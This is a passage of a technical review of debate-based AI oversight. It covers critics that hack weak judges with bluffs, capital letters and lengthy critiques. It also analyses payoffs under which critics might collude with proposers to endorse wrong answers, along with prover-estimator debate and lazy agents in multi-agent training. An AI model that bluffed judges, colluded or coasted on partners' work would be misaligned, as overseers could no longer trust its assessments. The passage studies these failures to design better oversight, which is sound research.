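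The lawyer comparison also assumes that the critic looks hard for real flaws, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their critic fell short of this. It did try to point out specific mistakes when there were any, but it also used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a supposedly catastrophic error. A critic that can win this way has less reason to search for the subtle mistakes that a weak judge would miss.

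### Word limits

A word limit was the only fix that either team showed could restrain the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to their blog post. This would be expected if the critic had reached the last row of the table, where right answers earn hardly more than wrong ones.

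Limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, and the critic could still reason at length in private. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, at least with current models and protocols, a critic will probably hack the judge unless the designers restrict the players in some way.

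It isn't clear how much longer the critiques could be before the problem returned. The Qwen3-30B study allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, which is several hundred words, and its critic overwhelmed the Llama judge. But that judge was a different and smaller model, so critique length may not have been the main reason.

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit stops the critic from describing subtle mistakes clearly enough for the judge to follow. They did not measure this effect directly, but accuracy on these problems was similar with limits of 50 and 150 words. The limit may matter less in competition mathematics, where a critic can often state an error in a short paragraph. The critic that showed why 15.86 could not be the minimum needed fewer than 100 words. An error that depends on several distant parts of a large program could easily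 need more.

A word limit doesn't change the rewards either. The critic in the counting problem still loses its 0.125 if it confirms that 47 is right, although it has less room to mislead the judge.

### Changing who speaks last

A final rebuttal by the proposer, which helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, removes the critic's last word. But the critic still reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that can withstand any attack, and Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to this difference.

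The Qwen3-30B researchers suggest having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. This alone would not prevent a back-stab, because the critic could still agree in its first turn and attack in its closing statement, which the proposer could not see while writing its own. The judge would also have to disregard any objection first raised in a closing statement. The critic would then have to raise its objection early enough for the proposer to answer it.

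### Penalising bluffs

The same researchers also propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would give the critic a reason not to bluff, but if the judge decides which critiques are spurious, the penalty depends on the same weak judgement that the critic exploits.

Suppose a bluff wins the critic two votes, worth 0.25. If the judge recognises 40% of bluffs, the penalty must exceed 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 to deter bluffing. If it recognises only 20%, the penalty must exceed 1.25. Now suppose a real but subtle objection wins one vote, worth 0.125, and the judge mistakes it for a bluff 15% of the time. With the smaller penalty, the critic would lose about 0.09 on average, so the objection would still be worth making. With the larger one, the critic would lose about 0.19 on average and would do better to keep quiet. With a poor judge, a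 penalty strong enough to stop bluffs could therefore also suppress the subtle criticism that the judge most needs.

The proposer's reward would also need careful design. If the proposer received whatever the critic lost, it would have an incentive to call every objection spurious. In the DeepMind runs, the proposer accused the critic of bad faith in its rebuttals even without such a reward.

Some judges may penalise bluffs without a special rule. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, ran debates in which the critic could not reason privately before writing. The critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one. The group reports that by then the judge had become suspicious and was less likely to believe the critic. A false objection can therefore hurt the critic within a single debate, if the judge can see it is false.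 Private reasoning removes much of this penalty, because the critic can discard its weaker ideas before the judge reads them.

Kenton and colleagues report no training experiments with simultaneous closing statements or a penalty for spurious critiques. The Qwen3-30B researchers said they had begun working on improvements to the game, but gave no results for either proposal.

### Leaving the critic untrained

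A critic whose weights never change cannot learn to exploit the judge. It could still catch mistakes, and it could be prompted to concede when it finds none. Arcadia Alignment tested how much is lost by keeping the critic's weights fixed, using repeated sampling as a low-compute stand-in for training.

For each question, the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge estimated the chance that the proposer was right after reading each pair. To imitate a trained critic, the group calculated what would happen if the critic drew *m* critiques at random and used the most damaging. If *k* is a critique's rank among *M*, counting from the least damaging, the chance of using it is

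(*k*/*M*)<sup>*m*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/*M*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With 50 critiques and *m* = 10, the most damaging one appears 18% of the time, compared with 2% if the critic picks at random. The group applied the same method to the proposer, favouring the solutions that did best with the judge.

On programming problems, choosing solutions only by the judge's opinion made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic that picked its critiques at random corrected this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones barely changed accuracy on programming problems, formal proofs, or visual puzzles. This may suggest that the proposer mainly needs some critic, and that training the critic adds little.

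Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs that trained only the proposer. With a frozen critic, the results were no better than RLAIF without a critic, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train both players together. They don't publish figures for these runs.

The two findings may be compatible. Over a long training run, a proposer can develop a trick and reuse it on later questions, and a frozen critic may never learn to expose it. Picking the best of a few solutions to one question doesn't give the proposer that chance. Arcadia Alignment also describes its result as inconclusive. The main experiment covered 28 questions, selecting critiques more strongly made the estimates noisier, and on some individual questions the choice of critique did have a significant effect.

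The sampling method has the same limitation for the critic. Picking the most damaging of 50 critiques cannot show a critic learning one all-purpose condemnation and using it on every problem, as the Qwen3-30B critic did. The method may therefore underestimate both what training adds to a critic and the harm that training can do.

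## Payoffs that let a critic agree

In the comments on their June 2026 post, Elasky and colleagues describe a reward under which a critic could do better by confirming a right answer than by attacking it. If the proposer and critic disagree, one wins and the other loses. If they agree, both get nothing when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong. The reward is mixed-sum because the two payoffs add up to zero after a disagreement but to less than zero after a shared mistake.

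The group planned to use this reward in reinforcement learning but does not appear to have published any training results. Elasky and colleagues' preprint tests a format in which the critic declares whether it agrees before the speeches begin and cannot switch sides afterwards. In training, that rule would remove the incentive for the back-stab that the Qwen3-30B critic learned, because a critic that had declared its agreement would lose if the judge rejected the answer.

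### When disagreeing pays

The comment gives no amounts, so the figures here are only an illustration. The winner of a disagreement receives *d* and the loser −*d*. After agreeing on a wrong answer, each debater loses *b*. A trainer without an answer key has only the judge's verdict to go by, so "wrong" has to mean that the judge rejects the answer. Call the probability of rejection *w*, and assume at first that it stays the same whatever the critic says. The critic then expects to earn

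*wd* − (1 − *w*)*d* = (2*w* − 1)*d*

by disagreeing, and −*wb* by agreeing. Disagreeing pays better when

*w* > *d* / (2*d* + *b*).

With no joint loss (*b* = 0), the critic should disagree when the chance of rejection is above 1/2. If the joint loss is as large as the loss from a failed attack (*b* = *d*), the threshold falls to 1/3.

| Chance that the judge rejects the answer | Disagree | Agree, no joint loss | Agree, joint loss of *d* |
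|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8*d* | 0 | −0.1*d* |
| 0.4 | −0.2*d* | 0 | −0.4*d* |
| 0.6 | 0.2*d* | 0 | −0.6*d* |
| 0.9 | 0.8*d* | 0 | −0.9*d* |

The joint loss gives the critic more reason to look for mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the judge will reject an answer, and the critic can learn the verdict in advance by checking carefully. With no joint loss, a critic that agrees without checking earns 0, while one that checks earns *d* a fifth of the time, so checking is worth 0.2*d*. With a joint loss of *d*, a critic that agrees without checking loses 0.2*d* on average, so checking is worth 0.4*d*.

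The same loss also leads the critic to attack answers that the judge will probably accept. At *w* = 0.4, an attack fails more often than it succeeds, but the critic still loses less on average by attacking than by agreeing. The proposer earns nothing from a clear solution that everyone accepts, whereas a solution with a 40% chance of rejection provokes an attack and earns it 0.2*d* on average. The proposer therefore gains by making its solution look just doubtful enough to put *w* between 1/3 and 1/2. With no joint loss, the critic attacks only when the proposer expects to lose, so the proposer has no such incentive.

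### When the critic can sway the judge

A critic's speech is supposed to change the verdict, so *w* can't really be fixed. Let *u* be the chance of rejection after the critic agrees, and *v* the chance after it attacks. Disagreeing now pays better when

*v* > 1/2 − *ub* / (2*d*).

When the critic agrees with the right answer to the counting problem, 47, one of the judge's eight votes still goes against it, so *u* is 0.125. If *b* equals *d*, an attack has to bring *v* above about 0.44 to earn more than agreeing. A quibble that wins two more votes brings *v* to only 0.375. The critic would earn −0.25*d* for the quibble and −0.125*d* for agreeing, so it should agree. Under the constant-sum reward, the same quibble would have earned the critic more than agreeing. The mixed-sum reward would therefore discourage the minor complaints that won a vote or two in the DeepMind runs.

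It would not discourage a bluff that works. If an invented flaw turns six of the eight votes against 47, the critic earns 0.5*d*. A critic that could get 70% of right answers rejected, like the harsh one in the earlier table, would earn 0.4*d* on average by attacking them and would have no reason to agree. Training could produce such a critic even if false attacks fail at first. The critic would still be rewarded for persuasive attacks on wrong answers, and some of what it learned from them, such as a confident tone, would probably work against right answers too.

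Untrained critics may already be close to the point where bluffing is the better strategy. Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, for three pairs of models. Recall was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic's assessment was right, but 0.47 to 0.56 when it was wrong. They suspect that these judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny. If a false attack on a right answer misled the judge as often as the critic's other errors did, *v* would be between 0.44 and 0.53, which is around the threshold or above it. This comparison is loose because the figures appear to combine attacks on right answers with endorsements of wrong ones, and because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would struggle anyway.

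Persuasion can also lead the critic to endorse a wrong answer. Suppose the proposer makes a subtle mistake. If the critic explains it as well as it can, the judge has a 40% chance of rejecting the answer, but if the critic vouches for the answer, that chance falls to 10%. With *b* equal to *d*, honest criticism earns −0.2*d* and vouching earns −0.1*d*. The critic does better by endorsing an answer it knows is wrong, and the proposer benefits too. Under the constant-sum reward, the critic would earn 0.4 for the criticism and 0.1 for the endorsement. So a critic that is free to agree may keep quiet about exactly the mistakes that a weak judge finds hard to follow. Kenton and colleagues hope to prevent collusion by ensuring that small steps towards it don't increase a debater's reward, but in this example such a step does.

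Both problems arise because the reward depends on what the judge decides. If an answer key determined which answers were wrong, no speech could change *w*, and the critic would only have to estimate whether the answer was right. A trainer with answer keys for some questions could train a critic on those questions.

### Critics trained with an answer key

Kenton and colleagues tried this after their critic's reward levelled off early in training, to find out whether the model could do better. A fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions. They trained only the critic and used the reference answers to compute its reward in two different ways.

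In the B-judge version, the critic earned a reward when its own assessment of the solution matched the truth. It could support or criticise the solution, and its reward did not depend on convincing anyone. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well, even on validation problems. This makes it less likely that the critic in the main experiment attacked right answers merely because it could not have learned to recognise them.

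In the other version, B-convince, the critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend right answers and refute wrong ones. This is close to an ideal reward for an honest critic, since the critic gets nothing for persuading the judge to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. But the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. Kenton and colleagues left the cause to later work and did not examine the critiques in detail.

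Noise in the judge's votes could slow learning, as a rough calculation shows. If the judge votes eight times, as in the main experiment, and is equally likely to vote either way, the share of votes for the true verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If a better critique raises the probability of a true vote from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected gain of 0.1 is smaller than this random variation, so the trainer has to compare many critiques to detect it. In B-judge, by contrast, switching from the wrong assessment to the right one raises the reward from its lowest value to its highest, without any voting.

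The rewards in the two versions measure different things, so Kenton and colleagues caution against comparing reward levels directly. They still see the slow progress as evidence of a limit on how much debate can teach a critic. In their view, leading a judge to the truth, whichever side it is on, appears harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

The result also suggests that, under the mixed-sum reward, a critic might first learn when to agree. That choice would affect its reward strongly and immediately, much as in B-judge, while its skill at changing the judge's mind would improve more slowly. But the critic would be rewarded for matching the judge's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. If the judge usually accepted 53, the critic would learn to agree with 53. It could learn to predict the judge's verdicts well, including the mistaken ones,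 without helping the judge at all.

### Allowing draws

Allowing a debate to end in a draw is another way to avoid making the critic argue against a right answer. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs, and the results were similar to or worse than ordinary RLAIF without a critic. They give no figures for these runs and don't say how they rewarded a draw. They explain the results as they did for the frozen critic, by saying that both players must train together, but both can do so with or without draws.

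One possible explanation is that draws hid the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose a draw gives each side a reward of 0.5, and the critic accepts a draw whenever it expects to win less than half the votes. Suppose also that attacking a right answer would win the critic a quarter of the votes, leaving the proposer with 0.75, while attacking a subtly wrong answer would win three eighths, leaving the proposer with 0.625. The critic prefers a draw in both cases, so the proposer gets 0.5 for either answer and loses its small advantage for being right. The joint loss in the mixed-sum reward would preserve some of this advantage if the judge still rejected wrong answers more often than right ones after the two sides agreed.

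These runs make it less safe to assume that removing the pressure to disagree will improve training. They don't rule out the payoff that Elasky and colleagues proposed, since draws in the runs may have worked quite differently.

Researchers have also wanted to allow draws because they might help with obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot find the flaw. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan in which a debate could end undecided if neither side gave the judge a complete and convincing argument.

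### Paying for accurate probabilities

A newer proposal, prover-estimator debate, lets the critic express doubt about each part of an argument instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but he doesn't have to locate a mistake. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

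In their example of an obfuscated argument, Alice takes a huge number that is the product of two large primes and claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both players can quickly learn from a standard test that a factor exists, but no known method would let either of them find it in a reasonable time. In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob has to choose which subclaim to challenge. He knows that one of them is false but can only guess which.

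In the new protocol, Bob can say that. If there are ten ranges and one contains a factor, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. On average, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she is wrong and loses 0.9, so she gains nothing overall. She can profit only if she knows something about the ranges that Bob does not.

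A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers how likely they are to be true or false together.
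4. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from Bob's distribution and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

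If Alice's total reward is *R*, Bob's is −*R*, so the game is zero-sum, like a debate in which the critic earns more when the judge rejects the answer. But Bob gains nothing by doubting a true claim that Alice can defend, because she can bet against a probability that is too low. His best policy is to agree with a sound argument, even though the game has no special reward for agreement.

The counting problem shows why. Alice claims the answer is 47 because there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both. Bob dishonestly gives her answer a probability of 0.4, and she calls this too low. If he then admits that all three subclaims are certain, her answer counts as true and she gains 0.6 times the stake for that round. He could instead stay consistent by giving the claim about multiples of 3 a probability of 0.4. Her average gain in that round is then zero, but she picks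 that subclaim next, a person counts the multiples, and she gains 0.6 times the next stake. The stakes rise each round, so Bob makes his loss larger by postponing it.

Bob could also spread his error across the three subclaims by claiming a 60% chance that one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He would then give each subclaim a probability of 0.8, which is only 0.2 too low, while still giving the whole answer a probability of 0.4. For Alice to recover the full 0.6, the next stake has to be three times as large.

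Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the true subclaims' values can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to compensate. For the counting argument, ρ is 3 because the conclusion needs all three subclaims. Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

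This protocol requires a form of engagement, since Bob must respond to every specific claim Alice makes, but he responds with numbers and never has to explain them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the 2018 proposal, and they hope later protocols can combine the two approaches.

### What the theorem requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Alice answers almost every question correctly whenever the players are close to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob then chooses his best response to it. In practice, they recommend training Bob for several updates per update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent that has adapted to her.

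The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions for which there are checkable proofs of either answer, and it assumes human judgement is right about the smallest subclaims. Alice must be able to answer the original question and every subclaim in some stable breakdown of it. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few.

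These conditions have to hold on nearly every question. If ρ is 4 and an argument has three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if the first two conditions, provability and stability, each fail on at most about one question in 25,600. The reward for honesty is also small. In the same example, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/256, but the last round alone can change her reward by up to 1 in either direction, so a trainer would need many debates to detect the benefit of honesty.

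The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by starting with uninformative probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure on the questions debate is meant for. The proof leaves open whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find a good enough Bob.

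If the argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though she is right. Mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such steps by machine in the proof language Lean. But an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because a suitable Bob can still keep her average reward low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safer than one that rewards a dishonest Alice.

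According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard University tried to train language models with this protocol. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, but had separate weights. Much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for human judgement.

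Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, so the prover had at most about 20 updates. This schedule follows the advice to train Bob more often than Alice, but the reward departs from the protocol. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the Brier score, which penalises it by (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its probability for a subclaim and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 each time. The Brier score encourages accurate probabilities, but it needs a true label for each subclaim, whereas the original protocol uses human judgement only in the last round.

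Even with these labels, the estimator hardly improved. Its Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its outputs had changed, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou also trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their provers' rewards were close to zero. The largest model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

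A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, although it could read the passage. Even accurate probabilities for such subclaims would reveal little about the original answer.

The results support a more modest conclusion than the one in Guan and Hou's abstract, where they write that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. The prover's behaviour barely changed, so it cannot have learned much of a strategy, and Guan and Hou themselves write that a frozen prover would probably have done about the same. They also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no accuracy figures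 for either. The results also omit the analysis of the models' internal representations promised in the abstract.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and call it structural rather than a matter of scale. But the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and limited computing power. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

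The experiment is weak evidence against the theorem because it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The prover could not break claims into coherent parts, let alone answer them all, and the estimator was far from a best response. Guan and Hou agree that their results do not refute the theory. The results are better evidence of a practical difficulty, since the protocol requires both models to have skills that small models lack, and the models did not learn those skills from the reward in the time available.

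The theory may even predict low rewards. Guan and Hou summarise it as predicting a negative reward for a prover that makes incorrect claims, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on the reward, and that limit is close to zero for a prover that is always wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using this limit as a diagnostic. If Alice cannot support her claims, her average reward should stay below a known threshold, which would be a sign to the trainer that training has failed. The provers' near-zero or negative rewards look like such a sign, although Guan and Hou's reward formula differed from the original.

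Their account of earlier work has other errors. They write that the 2018 proof concerns debaters limited to polynomial-time computation, but it assumes unlimited computing power. They also write that the judge in the original protocol chooses which subclaims to examine, but the opposing debater does. They credit the 2023 study of human debaters to Michael, Shlegeris and Perez, of whom only Michael was an author. None of these mistakes affects their measurements, but the paper is not a reliable source on the history of debate.

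A fairer test would start with models that can already do each part of the task. Guan and Hou recommend first checking that the stand-in for human judgement gives consistent answers. They would then collect coherent breakdowns of claims and train the estimator on them until its probabilities are accurate. They would train the two players against each other only after that, and turn to obfuscated arguments once that training was stable.

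## Team rewards and agents that stop contributing

Some researchers train models to debate as a team. Several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and may revise their own, and the trainer rewards them for correct final answers. This kind of debate has no judge to persuade, unlike the games with mixed-sum payoffs. The aim is usually to make the group more accurate, and only rarely to improve supervision of a strong model.

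Agents that can revise their answers have a reason to read each other's working, but if each agent is scored separately, they still have no reason to correct each other. An agent benefits from helping its partner only if it gets some credit for the partner's improvement. The simplest way to do this is to give the whole team one reward, but then an agent that contributes nothing receives as much as the one that solved the problem.

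### One reward for two agents

If A solves the counting problem alone and B only repeats that the answer is 47, both receive a reward of 1. Both would also receive 1 if B caught A counting 15 twice and saved the team from answering 53. The credit assignment problem is working out which agent deserves the reward. One solution is to give B the difference between the team's result and the result the team would have had without B.

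| What B does | Result with B | Result without B | Shared reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats A's 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects A's 53 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Talks A out of 47 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves A's 53 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shared reward still favours helpful messages on average, but the difference is hard to detect. Suppose the team is right in 75% of attempts when B repeats A's answer and in 80% when B checks it. Checking adds 0.05 to the average reward, while each result is either 0 or 1. The trainer would need about 550 attempts of each kind before that difference was twice its standard error. If checking also takes extra words or turns that the training method discourages, B may never learn to do it.

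A shared benefit can even give an agent a reason to leave the work to others. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, analyse a game with two agents and two turns. An agent that works independently earns *R*<sub>ind</sub> in a turn, and one that contributes ideas to the group earns a smaller amount, *R*<sub>col</sub>. Once the group has enough contributions, everyone earns *R*<sub>syn</sub>, which is larger than either. Against a partner that contributes with probability π, they find that contributing is best when

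(*R*<sub>syn</sub> − *R*<sub>ind</sub>) π ≥ *R*<sub>ind</sub> − *R*<sub>col</sub>.

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the partner has to contribute at least half the time. They conclude that a model trained with a fixed, unhelpful partner will learn to be unhelpful, so the agents should train together.

This condition follows if the group needs both agents to contribute. Park and colleagues, however, set the threshold at one contribution. If the benefit arrives in the next turn, 1 − π then replaces π in the calculation, so the agent should contribute only if its partner does so at most half the time, and otherwise leave the work to its partner. A mathematics problem that either model could solve alone looks more like the one-contribution game.

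### A solver that left its turns blank

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found what they call lazy agents in an existing training method, ReMA. In ReMA, a planner breaks the problem into steps and comments on progress, and a solver does the calculations, so the two agents are not debaters with rival answers. They share weights and take turns, and the trainer gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

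After this training, the solver often left its turn blank, copied the planner's last message, or summarised it. The planner did almost all the reasoning. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues hid one message at a time from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect, but the effect of the solver's messages fell almost to zero during training.

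The team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, also fell slightly, from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the ReMA team averaged 51.97% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The same model trained to work alone averaged 55.08%, so adding the second agent made the system worse.

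Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a term in ReMA's training objective that divides by the number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a four-turn dialogue both succeed and earn the same reward, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so training reinforces each message in the shorter dialogue twice as strongly. Dialogues with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so this weighting favored them.

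Zhang and colleagues' argument is incomplete because the same weights apply to failures. Their theorem implies that messages in a short failed dialogue should also be discouraged twice as strongly, yet they write that short failures receive a smaller penalty. If short and long dialogues succeeded equally often, the two effects would roughly cancel, so the term should favour short dialogues only where they already succeed more often than average. Still, putting the term back into their finished method lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 52.34% to 47.85%.

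### Credit for what happens next

Removing the turn average did not fully restore the solver's contribution, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence. They compare the probability of the next message with and without the current one in view:

influence = log *p*(next message | full history) − log *p*(next message | history without this message).

Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward messages for having less influence, but their description suggests this is a slip. A single comparison could depend on an accident of wording, so they average the score over messages from other attempts that mean nearly the same thing. They then standardise this average and add a tenth of it to the ordinary signal for a correct final answer.

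This penalises copying. If B repeats A's 47, deleting B's message changes little, because A's original is still there. It also penalises honest confirmation. If B recounts the multiples and agrees with 47, the next message may be much the same as it would have been without B.

Influence can also be harmful, as when B wrongly claims the answer is 53 and A believes it. The small weight on influence, 0.1, limits this risk. Suppose the failed attempt scores one standard deviation below average on correctness and B's message scores two above average on influence. The total is −1 + 0.1 · 2 = −0.8, so training still discourages the message.

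The complete method, Dr. MAMR, averaged 58.43% on the seven benchmarks, 3.35 points above the model trained alone. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 62.49% and the model trained alone averaged 58.05%. Leaving out the influence reward reduced accuracy from 52.34% to 45.31% on OlympiadBench and from 62.5% to 52.5% on AMC23, though the AMC23 drop is only four problems out of 40.

In longer exchanges, the solver tended to build on its own early mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues let it discard its earlier replies and start again. They reward a restart if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Without this option, accuracy on OlympiadBench was 50.58%, so restarting contributed less than the influence reward.

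Park and colleagues credit helpers in a different way, using the quality of later answers. A trained verifier gives each answer a score *V*, its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. For the last two rounds of a discussion between A and B, with both rounds counting equally, A's earlier message earns

½ [ *V*(A's earlier answer) + ½ ( *V*(A's final answer) + *V*(B's final answer) ) ].

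Suppose the verifier scores 47 as 1 and 53 as 0, A answers 47 throughout, and B starts with 53. A's message earns 0.75 if B keeps 53 and 1 if B changes to 47, so helping B is worth 0.25 to A. Under separate scoring, A would earn nothing for helping. A receives the same credit if B finds the mistake without reading A's message, because the formula depends on B's next answer and not on what caused it. In the final round, each agent earns only its own score, and its message can no longer help anyone.

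Park and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.4 billion parameters, on school math problems from GSM8K and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They compared it with the same model without this training. After the first exchange of answers on GSM8K, the untrained agents changed 10.2% of their responses from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong, so discussion hardly helped. For the trained agents, the figures were 14.3% and 2.3%.

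Without discussion, the trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% for the untrained model. They had therefore become better at using other answers, not at mathematics. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 discussions between untrained models did not teach the same skill, and accuracy in the second and third rounds fell by about 11 points.

Training can also target the communication between agents instead of the agents themselves. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, train a small filter that decides which replies each debater reads. The filter earns a large reward when a reply turns a wrong answer into a right one, and an equally large penalty for the reverse. It also earns a smaller reward for withholding replies from an agent that is already right. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.2% with the filter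 and 65.7% when every agent read every reply, with reported uncertainties of about 2 and 3 points respectively. Because the debaters' weights never change, this reward cannot teach them to argue.

### Counting answers or weighing arguments

An agent can improve its answer by finding a mistake in a peer's reasoning or by noticing which answer most of its peers gave. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates the two. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Peers' answers add to the tallies, and so does the agent's own assessment of their reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call private critique.

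Suppose an agent has 6 points for 47 and 4 for 53, so its belief in 47 is 0.6. It reads five peers that are as reliable as it is, and on average three of them say 47 and two say 53. The tallies become 9 and 6, and its belief is still 0.6. Now suppose it also checks their working and adds five more points. If it splits them 3 to 2, again nothing changes. If it gives four to 47, the tallies are 13 and 7, and its belief rises to 0.65. In general, with the right answer's current share written as *p*, the expected rise is

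(points that the critique gives to the right answer − *p* × all points from the critique) / new total,

which here is (4 − 0.6 · 5) / 20 = 0.05.

In this model, counting peers' answers doesn't make an individual agent more accurate on average, though a majority vote can make the group more accurate. Individual agents improve only by judging the reasoning better than they would by relying on their present beliefs. The model assumes that an agent's peers are on average as reliable as the agent, so it doesn't cover a weak agent among strong ones, which would gain from just counting answers.

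Park and colleagues' extra bonuses show how easily a reward can encourage agents to count their peers' answers. One bonus rewards an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one when most of its peers are already right, and penalises it for abandoning a right answer in the same situation. With this bonus, the share of responses in which an agent left a right majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%, while the share in which an agent joined one fell slightly, from 22.9% to 21.9%. The bonus mainly made agents less likely to leave a correct majority, and they could stay with it without assessing anyone's argument.

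Another bonus rewards an agent for giving a right answer shortly before the majority adopts it. This bonus comes closest to rewarding persuasion, but it had almost no effect. Park and colleagues report that it made performance slightly worse. The column labels in their results appear to be swapped, which would mean it made performance slightly better, but either way the change was no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

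Liu and colleagues' training method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, shows the model just two solutions that disagree, so counting answers can't help it choose. The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. The trainer picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then puts them in random order. The prompt presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. It asks the model to list the conflicts, explain any mistakes and give a final answer, which earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Choosing the pair this way also avoids showing the model two solutions that agree, which would leave it nothing to dispute.

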